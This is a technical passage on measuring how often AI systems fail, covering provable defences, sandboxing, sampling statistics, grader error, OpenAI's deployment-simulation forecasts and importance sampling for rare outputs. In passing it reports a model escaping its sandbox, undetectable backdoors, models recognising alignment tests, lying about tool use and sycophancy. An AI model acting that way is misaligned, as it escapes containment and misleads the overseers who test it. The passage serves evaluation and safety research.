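We can compare an attack's cost with what a particular attacker could afford. Few curious teenagers would spend $14,200 on a jailbreak, but a state or a well-funded criminal group might. The figure has little meaning for ordinary users, who aren't searching for a failure.

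### What could prove that a failure is unreachable

One possibility is a proof that covers every permitted input. Since p(x), the chance of failure on input x, is seldom exactly zero, the proof would have to show that it never exceeds some tiny number ε. An attacker with k tries would then have at most a k · ε chance of success, even if they used the results of earlier tries to choose the next one. If ε were one in a billion, a million tries would give the attacker at most a 0.1% chance.

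Nobody has such a proof for a large language model that accepts arbitrary text. For image classifiers, a method called randomised smoothing provides guarantees for small changes. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and uses the most common answer. Suppose that the noise has standard deviation s and that one answer comes up with a probability of at least q, where q is above one half. Then no change to the image shorter than

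s × (the normal quantile of q)

can alter the result. This is the distance that Ford and colleagues' formula gives for an error rate of 1 − q. With s = 0.25 and q = 0.99, it is 0.58. The defender has to estimate q by sampling, so even this guarantee holds only at a chosen level of confidence.

The distances guaranteed by provable defences are usually smaller than changes that people can't see, and the calculations take a lot of computation, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a successful attack on such defences. The attack doesn't disprove the guarantees, because a proof covers only the changes it specifies, and an attacker can use larger ones that people still don't notice.

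Undetectable backdoors are another obstacle. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if someone can plant one through a robust training method, the resulting classifier has an error close to every input, but no efficient test can distinguish it from a robust classifier. Inspecting the finished classifier would then not be enough. They suggest that the trainer could instead prove it had run the agreed training algorithm correctly, with random numbers it didn't choose. This would rule out planted backdoors but not accidental failures.

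For agents, there is often an easier option, because many of their failures are actions that software can block. An agent without a network connection can't send a company's files to a stranger, whatever it reads or writes. Evaluators then only have to show that the surrounding software blocks the action, without predicting the model's behaviour. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, agrees with the outside tester that people should run coding agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment, if an attack is at all likely. The sandbox should restrict network access and contain no passwords or other credentials.

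The sandbox has to work. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* mentions an experimental model that escaped from its sandbox by combining several software flaws. Restrictions also make agents less useful, since an agent that can't send email can't send the messages its user wants. They don't help when the failure is the text a chatbot writes, such as instructions for a weapon, because a chatbot has to be able to write text.

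## Measuring failure rates on representative use

A random sample of real use that contains no failures puts an upper limit on how often a failure happens, which a failed attack does not. In representative sampling, evaluators pick interactions at random from a system's logs, and a grader checks each one. The share that are failures estimates prevalence. Evaluators don't need to know D(x), the share of use that each input makes up, because inputs appear in the sample roughly in proportion to how common they are in real use.

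The precision of a measured failure rate depends mostly on how many failures the sample contains. If a million interactions include 100 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 81 to 122 per million. If they include ten, it runs from about 5 to 18 per million, so the top of the range is nearly four times the bottom.

### Samples with no failures

Let P be the prevalence, and suppose that the n draws are independent. The chance that all n are harmless is (1 − P)^n. The usual upper limit for P is the value at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

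(1 − P)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − P) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When P is small, ln(1 − P) is close to −P, so

P ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, evaluators who find no failures in 10,000 randomly drawn interactions can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 interactions in 10,000 fail. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one such sample in 20 would contain no failures.

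Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give 1 − α^(1/n) as the exact limit for any confidence level 1 − α. They wrote for medical researchers, who often have only a few patients. In their example, up to 31% of patients on a first dose of the cancer drug cisplatin permanently lose some hearing. If seven patients take an additional protective treatment and none loses any hearing, the researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%.

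The same formula shows how large a sample needs to be. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, evaluators need about 3/P draws:

| True failure rate | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 200,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 30,000,000 | 2% |

The rule of three holds only for the distribution the sample came from. If 600,000 interactions sampled from a homework helper include no failures, they support an upper limit of 1 in 200,000 on the homework helper's failure rate, but no limit for a crisis line that uses the same model. The limit is also weaker for small groups of users. If 1% of the homework helper's users write in Welsh, and they use it as much as everyone else, only about 6,000 of the sampled interactions are theirs, so the limit for them is about 1 in 2,000.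 If the logs leave out a tenth of all use, the sample can't rule out that every missing interaction failed.

The samples must also be independent. Failures can cluster within a conversation, so 600,000 messages from 6,000 long conversations are weaker evidence than 600,000 messages each taken from a different conversation.

Medical researchers have similar trouble interpreting reports that a drug caused no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they checked for side effects. For AI systems, the last question is how thoroughly the grader detects failures.

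### Grader error when failures are rare

Suppose one interaction in 100,000 is a failure, and the grader catches every failure but wrongly flags one harmless interaction in 10,000. In 100,000 interactions, it will flag about 11, of which ten are false alarms. The flagged rate is then about 11 times the true failure rate, even though the grader classifies 99.99% of interactions correctly.

If the grader's error rates are known, evaluators can correct for them. By the earlier formula, a grader that catches a share t of failures and wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses gives an expected flagged rate q of t · P + f · (1 − P). Solving for P gives

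P = (q − f) / (t − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) attributes this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen and applies it to language models that grade other models. In the example, q is 11 per 100,000, f is 10 per 100,000 and t is 1, so the correction gives the right value for P, 1 per 100,000.

But f has to be known very precisely. If f were really 5 per 100,000, the same 11 flags would mean a prevalence of 6 per 100,000. To estimate f, people have to check the grader's verdicts on harmless responses. Even if they checked a million, they would find only about 100 false alarms. With a count that small, f could be anywhere from about 8 to 12 per 100,000, and the corrected prevalence anywhere from zero to about 3 per 100,000.

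Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes both this uncertainty and the uncertainty from the main sample. In one of their examples, about 200 human-labelled responses are enough for an interval ten percentage points wide. That may be narrow enough to compare how often two models answer correctly, but it is far too wide to measure a failure that happens once in 100,000 interactions. Drawing a larger main sample doesn't help once the uncertainty about f dominates.

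*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable if the grader barely distinguishes failures from harmless responses, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the boundaries of a task, uses a grader that flags too many failures. It reports the uncorrected rates as its main result and uses the corrected rates only to check how sensitive its results are to grader error.

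For rare failures, it is usually better to have people read everything the grader flags. In the example, they would read 11 responses and find the real failure without needing to know f. This doesn't recover the failures the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) estimates that graders for agents handling customers' transactions caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. In one case the grader flagged nothing. No correction can recover the true rate from that, so the paper concludes that a flagged rate near zero is uninformative.

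The rule of three still works if t is known, but the limit becomes 3/(t · n). If a grader catches a fifth of failures, 600,000 interactions without a flag support a limit of 1 in 40,000 instead of 1 in 200,000. Evaluators can estimate t by planting failures, as in the tests of hidden behaviours described earlier, if the planted failures are about as hard to recognise as real ones.

### Simulating a release

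Logs show how a model behaves after its release. A developer who is deciding whether to release a new model doesn't have any logs for it yet. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), from June 2026, describes a way around this called Deployment Simulation, which replays old conversations with the new model:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an older model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
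2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add them to the list.
4. Fix the grader's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Software first removes account details and other identifying information from the conversations. By December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) had listed the method alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing.

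In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from the "Thinking" versions of four successive models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The team tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven were about harmful content, such as harassment or unsafe answers about self-harm, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search. GPT-5 Thinking did the grading.

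The researchers already had the real rates for the three earlier models when they ran the simulation. GPT-5.4 was a stricter test. They registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release, and then improved the simulation. They froze new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The forecasts they analysed were therefore blind to the results, but they weren't made entirely in advance.

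### Comparison with adversarially selected prompts

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a set of tests that OpenAI already used for decisions about releases, called Challenging Prompts. These are real prompts from users, but OpenAI selected them because they had made earlier models misbehave. They cover nine of the harmful-content categories. The results for GPT-5.4 show how little the failure rate on such prompts reveals about the rate in real use:

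| Category | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

GPT-5.4 failed on the selected prompts 2.5 times as often for violence as for sexual content, but in real use, failures involving sexual content were eight times as common as those involving violence. The failure rate on selected prompts was about 1,200 times the real rate for violence and about 60 times the real rate for sexual content, so no single conversion factor would work for both. In the last two categories, the model passed every selected prompt but still failed in ordinary conversations.

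A developer may mainly want to know whether a failure will become more or less common with the new model. Across three releases and nine categories, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of 27 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and the Challenging Prompts in seven. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six errors were in the extremism category, where no model had failed on any of the selected prompts, so the test couldn't detect a change. Across all 27 cases, including those where the rate hardly changed, the simulation was right in 20 and the Challenging Prompts in 16.

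The researchers turned Challenging Prompts results into forecasts of real rates by fitting a curve for each category to the three earlier models' test results and real rates. They then scored each forecast for GPT-5.4 by the probability it gave to the number of failures they later counted. The simulation scored better in six of the nine categories, with a p-value of 0.047 for the average difference. Nearly all of the advantage came from three categories. In one of them, non-violent wrongdoing, the real rate was 11.4 failures per 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted 12.0, and the forecast from the Challenging Prompts was 0.7.

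This p-value is weaker evidence than it looks. After seeing the real rates, Williams and colleagues found a mistake in their calculations for the Challenging Prompts. Correcting it reduced the number of categories in which the simulation did better from eight of nine to six, and raised the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047. They therefore describe the result as "post-registration rather than confirmatory". The forecasts registered before the release did better in seven categories, with a p-value of 0.13. The large gaps between test results and real rates are more convincing than the significance test.

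### Where the forecasts failed

The researchers also compared the simulation with a forecast that needs no simulation at all, which is that every failure will stay as common as it was with the previous model. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.657). Here are some of the forecasts, in failures per 100,000 replies:

| Category | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
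|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted a threefold increase in lying about tools, which nobody could have inferred from the old rates. It also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would halve, but that rate rose.

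Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the ones a developer most needs to know about. But nobody knows before a release which categories those will be. The comparison also favors the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in each of them. Assuming no change was more accurate in six of the other nine categories.

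The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from the previous model's 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies to 1.7, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Sampling error can't explain a gap of this size, so replaying more conversations wouldn't have closed it.

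To find the cause, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A faithful simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but this one didn't, and the mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. The researchers suspect a difference between the software that generated the replies and the software that serves ChatGPT's users, which they have since fixed. They estimate that without this mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The remaining error comes from changes in what people ask.

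Most forecasts were much closer. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 over the three releases. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that happens once in 1,000 replies from one that happens once in 100,000, but often not accurate enough to tell whether a new model is slightly better than the old one.

Calculator hacking was also the only real test of whether the method can discover new kinds of failure. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers' automated audit later detected it in a simulation of that release. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

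An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misalignment. The researchers concluded that any new kind it missed occurred in at most about 0.003% of the replies they sampled from. The rule of three would give a limit about seven times lower. Theirs is higher because they assumed that the audit reliably notices a new behaviour only if it appears at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new behaviours at once.

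### What the simulation left out

The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, OpenAI employees, customers on the Enterprise plan, the coding tool Codex, and everyone who reaches the models through other companies' software. The forecasts therefore apply to only part of the traffic. People may well prefer a temporary chat for the sensitive subjects on which some of these failures are most likely.

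The check after the release can't reveal this kind of error, because the observed rates come from the same filtered traffic. They also come from the same graders. If a grader wrongly flags five harmless replies in every 100,000, it will inflate the rates in both the simulation and the real conversations, and the forecast will still look accurate. False alarms on that scale could account for every case in a category like extremism, which had an observed rate of 4.6 per 100,000.

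OpenAI says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI therefore still relies on red teaming for rare and severe failures. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for the oversampling.

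The method also replays only one reply per conversation. If a new model makes people talk differently, or attracts people who want to do different things, the old conversations won't show it.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files, websites and other programs that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had a second model make up the response to each action, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with a coding agent. They gave this second model the original record, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past responses and read-only access to some services. Another model then tried to tell the simulated records from the real ones. It mistook the simulated record for the real one 11.6% of the time when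 the second model lacked these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had them, about what guessing would give.

### Models that recognise tests

Replayed conversations also look more like real use than artificial tests do, since they mostly are real use. This is an advantage because, according to OpenAI, models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

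Williams and colleagues measured the problem in GPT-5.2. They gave complete records of the model's behaviour to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each record came from a test. They also used a monitor to search the model's written reasoning for signs that it was thinking about being tested for alignment, or about oversight in general.

| Source of the records | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
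|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

Ordinary tests of coding and mathematics were nearly as easy to recognise, at 98.9% to 100%. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests came from people trying out its abilities or wanting help with schoolwork.

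These figures remove one reason to distrust the simulation's results, at least for a model whose written reasoning reflects what it is doing. They don't show how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, because a model can recognise a test and still answer as usual.

### Public conversations as a stand-in

Outside researchers can't usually sample a company's logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who both work at OpenAI, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with recent models and compared the results with OpenAI's private data.

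Williams and colleagues' comparison covered three of the models. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would fail less often in 63.9% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. WildChat is therefore accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but it is a weak basis for choosing between two similar models. Sheahan and Carroll found that a range covering 95% of individual forecasts had to allow for errors of up to a factor of 11.

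Replaying WildChat conversations produced the largest errors where use has changed most. About two-thirds of the conversations that Sheahan and Carroll replayed had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. People now give models much longer tasks that involve tools. Errors in the six categories most closely connected with such tasks were about 37 times as large as in the others. Sample size also limits which failures replay is likely to find. By the rule of three, a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of including a failure only if that failure occurs at a rate of at least three per 100,000 conversations.

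A model's private reasoning helps a grader decide whether a false statement was deliberate, but outsiders also can't see that reasoning for most commercial models. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the dishonesty categories only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, although the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

One of Sheahan and Carroll's results suggests that adversarial tests can sometimes predict how models compare in ordinary conversation. They replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For 11 of the models, they could compare the ranking by how often replies were judged misaligned with a ranking from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations meant to bring out serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the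 55 pairs of models.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the similar rankings. Models that behave well in everyday conversations may also behave well under pressure, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as making things up. Newer models also tended to do better on both measures, which may matter because any two scores that improve over time will produce similar rankings. Even if both measures ranked the models identically, the rankings wouldn't show how often any model fails.

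### A common failure that testing didn't stop

A failure can be common in ordinary use and still get through testing. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a failure that affected even 1% of them would have reached five million people.

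Ordinary prompts were enough to trigger the failure, and no attacker was involved. Willison quotes OpenAI's admission that its offline evaluations of the update "generally looked good". He thinks the company's biggest mistake was trusting those evaluations and its A/B tests over the impressions of people who had tried the model and felt that something was off.

An A/B test gives the new version to a random group of users, so its inputs are about as representative as they can be. But these tests usually measure whether people like the new version, and people often like flattery. Even in a random sample of real use, a grader can miss a very common failure if nobody has told it to look for that failure. To catch such failures, people can read some of the sampled conversations without a list of known failures, or developers can run an open-ended audit like the one in Deployment Simulation.

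### Repeating benchmark prompts

Evaluators without real conversations can at least measure how often a model fails on a fixed set of prompts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) describes one such method, APST, which borrows from engineers who expose electronic parts to heat and vibration to make hidden faults appear sooner. Broadwater took five prompts from each of 18 risk categories in AIR-BENCH, a public safety benchmark, and sent each of the 90 prompts to four models up to 100 times.

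Repeating a prompt gives a much better estimate of p(x), the chance of failure on that prompt. By Carter and Woolson's formula, three harmless responses are compatible with a p(x) of up to 63%, and a hundred with a p(x) of up to 3%. Broadwater didn't change the prompts in response to the results, as an attacker would, so the failure rates are averages over a known set of inputs.

Two models with similar scores in a test with three responses per prompt had very different failure rates over 100 responses. Google's Gemma 3N scored 0.978 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989, where 1 is perfect. With repetition, Gemma failed in 19.5% of responses and GPT-OSS in 7.8%, a ratio of about 2.5. The ratio depends heavily on what counts as a failure:

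| Definition of failure | Gemma 3N | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content only | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Also responses that don't clearly refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Also gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Most of Gemma's failures were responses that avoided giving harmful instructions but never explicitly refused, while most of GPT-OSS's were incoherent text. Users might not consider some of those Gemma responses failures.

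Something besides the number of responses probably changed between the two tests, although Broadwater presents the gap between them as something that only repetition could reveal. The average over three responses and the average over 100 estimate the same quantity. Yet if we apply the first test's scoring rule to the labels from the second, Gemma gets about 0.88 instead of 0.978, and GPT-OSS about 0.92 instead of 0.989. Differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance.

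APST is also only a partial substitute for sampling real use. Broadwater multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries and gets about 19,500 expected failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma. This would be right only if users sent just those 90 prompts, each equally often. Most real queries have nothing to do with weapons, fraud or the benchmark's other subjects, so the real rate is probably far lower. If one query in 1,000 resembled the benchmark prompts, and Gemma failed on those at the same rate and on no others, it would fail about 20 times per 100,000 queries.

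Repeating the same prompts more times wouldn't fix this. Broadwater collected 9,000 responses from each model at the least random setting, but from only 90 different prompts. Even if those 90 had been a random sample of real queries and none had ever produced a failure, the rule of three would support only the conclusion that the model regularly fails on fewer than about one in 30 real queries.

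## Estimating failures too rare to observe by sampling

OpenAI doesn't expect to measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages by replaying random conversations. An adversarial search can find much rarer failures, but evaluators can estimate a failure rate from its results only if they know how much more often the search drew each input than real users send it. Estimating a rate this way is called importance sampling.

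### Weighting the results of a search

Let Q(x) be the probability that a test uses input x, and D(x) the share of x in real use. Evaluators draw n inputs from Q and run each of them once. They set cᵢ to 1 if the response to input xᵢ is a failure and to 0 if it isn't. Their estimate of prevalence is

(1/n) · Σ cᵢ · D(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

D(x) is the probability that a customer sends input x, Q(x) is the probability that a test uses it, and p(x) is the probability that it causes a failure. The estimate is the average number of failures per test, with each failure weighted by D(x)/Q(x). If the tests use an input 1,000 times as often as customers do, a failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure. Over many repetitions, the estimate averages Σ Q(x) · p(x) · D(x)/Q(x). Q(x) cancels, which leaves Σ D(x) · p(x), the prevalence.

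Suppose that one type of trigger makes up 1 in 100,000 real queries and causes a failure half the time, and that the model never fails on anything else. The true prevalence is 5 in a million, so a random sample of 1,000 queries has only a 0.5% chance of including a failure. Evaluators who know about the trigger can use it in half of their 1,000 tests and fill the other half with ordinary queries. They see 250 failures, each with a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. The estimate is

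250 × 0.00002 / 1,000 = 0.000005

The estimated failure rate is 5 per million queries, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.5 per million either way. At that rate, a random sample would need about 50 million queries to include 250 failures.

Suppose there is also a trigger that the evaluators don't know about. It appears in 1 in 10,000 queries and causes a failure a fifth of the time, and none of the ordinary queries on their list contains it.

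| Type of query | Share of real use | Share of tests | Failures seen | Estimated failures per million | True failures per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known trigger | 0.001% | 50% | 250 | 5 | 5 |
| Unknown trigger | 0.01% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Everything else | 99.989% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is still 5 in a million, but the true rate is now 25 in a million. The margin of error is as narrow as before, and the evaluators would have seen the same results if the unknown trigger didn't exist. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) states that the search must have some chance of drawing every input that occurs in real use and can cause a failure, a condition this search doesn't meet.

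One precaution is to draw some of the test inputs from real use. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) calls this defensive sampling and uses it to keep the weights from becoming too large. If half of the draws come from real use, no weight can exceed 2.

Defensive sampling satisfies the condition but doesn't guarantee a good estimate. If the evaluators in the example took their 500 ordinary queries at random from real use, they would have about a 1% chance of seeing a failure from the unknown trigger. One such failure would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate to about 2,000 in a million. The average over many such experiments would be correct, at 25 in a million, but about 99% of them would report about 5 in a million.

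### Why attack success rates lack these weights

In the example, 25% of the tests ended in a failure, and that share would be the same however rare the known trigger was in real use. The weights are needed to convert it into an estimate of how often ordinary users meet the failure.

Importance sampling weights each prompt x by D(x)/Q(x), where D(x) is the probability that an ordinary user sends x and Q(x) is the probability that the attacker's search arrives at it. In an ordinary attack, the attacker usually doesn't know D(x) and can seldom calculate Q(x). Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if someone can compute these ratios. Attackers would normally have to plan to compute them before starting the search.

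Finding a failure and measuring its rate also require choosing inputs differently. Uesato and colleagues note that the fastest way to find a failure is to repeatedly try the input with the highest p(x), the probability that input x causes a failure. The most precise estimate of the rate comes from drawing inputs in proportion to D(x) · √p(x), where D(x) is the share of real use that x makes up. Suppose that one prompt always causes a failure but makes up only a billionth of real use, while a common type of request makes up 1% and fails 1% of the time. An attacker should always use the prompt, but an evaluator estimating the rate should draw the common type of request a million times as often.

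### Rare inputs

A failure can be rare because few inputs cause it, as in the hypothetical model A, or because the model seldom fails on any given input, as in model B. Estimating the rate in the first case requires some knowledge of D.

Uesato and colleagues studied simulated agents, whose starting conditions they could draw from a known distribution. One kind of agent drove a car around randomly generated tracks, and a failure was any collision with a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body that started in a random standing posture, and a failure was a fall. The typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 attempts.

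The researchers needed to know which tracks and postures were dangerous, but the finished agents failed too rarely to show this. They therefore trained a predictor on records from earlier in training, when the agents failed more often. Next, they drew starting conditions at random and kept each one with a probability that rose with its predicted risk. Because they had set that probability, they could calculate the weights.

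| Attempts needed | Driving, random | Driving, with predictor | Humanoid, random | Humanoid, with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To find one failure (median agent) | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| To estimate the rate within a factor of three, 95% of the time | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

For the humanoid, the predictor reduced the effort of finding a failure by a factor of more than 3,000, but reduced the effort of estimating the failure rate by a factor of only 34. Finding a failure takes only one bad posture, whereas a good estimate has to include all the kinds of posture that lead to falls.

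Uesato and colleagues could check their estimates because they worked in simulation, where they could run 5 million random attempts at the driving task and 20 million with the humanoid. A predictor that underrates some dangerous starting conditions will often produce an estimate that is too low, and without such a check the error could go unnoticed. The predictor also helps little if the finished agent fails in ways that its earlier versions didn't. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest also running ordinary random tests and using those results instead if they include several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

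Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, studied the problem in language models with only one, two or four layers, far smaller than any commercial chatbot. The models always output the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), and the rare event was outputting a particular token picked in advance. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. Each input token was drawn independently, so D(x) was a product of known probabilities.

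Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution to find the true probabilities of rare events. They picked events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. One importance-sampling method sampled tokens more often if they made the event more likely. Another took a random walk through complete inputs, using an adapted jailbreak algorithm to propose each step. Both did better than random sampling. The random walk worked better on the largest of the three models, probably because each token's effect in that model depended more on the other tokens.

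Both methods still have to find an input that causes the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a 256-bit code computed from its input. We can estimate the probability of a chosen code as 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the codes as random, even though nobody could find an input that produces it. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried estimating probabilities from the model's internal activations. Their main method splits the activations from each of n inputs into two parts, then pairs every first part with every second part as if the two were independent, which gives n² artificial cases. It was less accurate than importance sampling in their tests, but it doesn't need to find a real input that causes the event.

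Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found problems with both approaches. For the rarest events, the input searches often found no trigger and returned an estimate of zero. The recombination method tended to overestimate because it treats the two parts as independent when they aren't. They also criticised the original scoring, which first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Someone evaluating a real system wouldn't have those probabilities.

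The paper's own method, which moves through the space of activations in stages, was usually less biased than the recombination method. But the recombination method could score better when underestimates were penalized heavily. For a catastrophic failure, an estimate ten times too high may well do less damage than an estimate of zero.

### Approaching a rare response in stages

The probabilities of real prompts are unknown. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* by defining an artificial distribution. Their method, RARETRAP, draws random points and uses a reference model's vocabulary to turn each into a prompt of about 40 tokens. They estimated how often such prompts cause extremely long or repetitive responses, which waste computing power.

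RARETRAP doesn't use importance weights. It breaks one small probability into several larger ones, which works because a response can be more or less long or repetitive. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the target was a response of at least 20,000 tokens:

1. Send 1,000 random prompts. A tenth of the responses are at least 878 tokens long.
2. Vary the prompts behind those responses until there are 1,000 prompts that all pass 878 tokens. A tenth of these reach 1,719 tokens.
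3. Do the same again from 1,719 tokens. A tenth of the new set reach 8,118 tokens.
4. Do the same from 8,118 tokens. About a third of the final set reach 20,000 tokens.

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. This took 3,700 runs of the model, because each new set reused 100 prompts from the one before. We would expect only about one response that long from 3,700 random prompts.

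The method needs only prompts and responses, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. But its results depend heavily on the artificial distribution. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimated share of over-long responses was 54.5% with prompts drawn from its own vocabulary and 0.9% with prompts drawn from a small Qwen model's. Eshra and colleagues say their results don't estimate prevalence in deployment. Using the small Qwen model as the reference for all ten open models they tested does allow a comparison between models, at least for this kind of prompt. The share of over-long responses ranged from 0.13% to 100%.

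Eshra and colleagues checked RARETRAP against random sampling in four cases, with five runs in each. In each case, the average estimate fell within the 95% interval from random sampling. They make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events. The method would also be hard to apply to a failure that either happens or doesn't, such as revealing a password, unless someone found a way to score near misses.

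### Rare responses to one input

For a fixed input, evaluators can calculate the weights without knowing anything about users. They sample responses from an altered version of the model that fails more often, and weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Each of these probabilities is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to the response's tokens. The weighted failure rate is an estimate of p(x) for that input, which evaluators would still have to average over D to get prevalence.

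Angell and colleagues create the altered model by steering. They compare the original model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, then add a multiple of the average difference to the activations as the model writes. If the steered model produces a particular harmful response with probability one in 1,000 and the original produces it with probability one in ten million, that response has a weight of 0.0001.

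Steering too strongly can produce harmful text that the original model would almost never write. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the steered model's probabilities with the original's, or switch to the original model after the first few tokens. They choose the settings automatically, using a tenth of the test requests.

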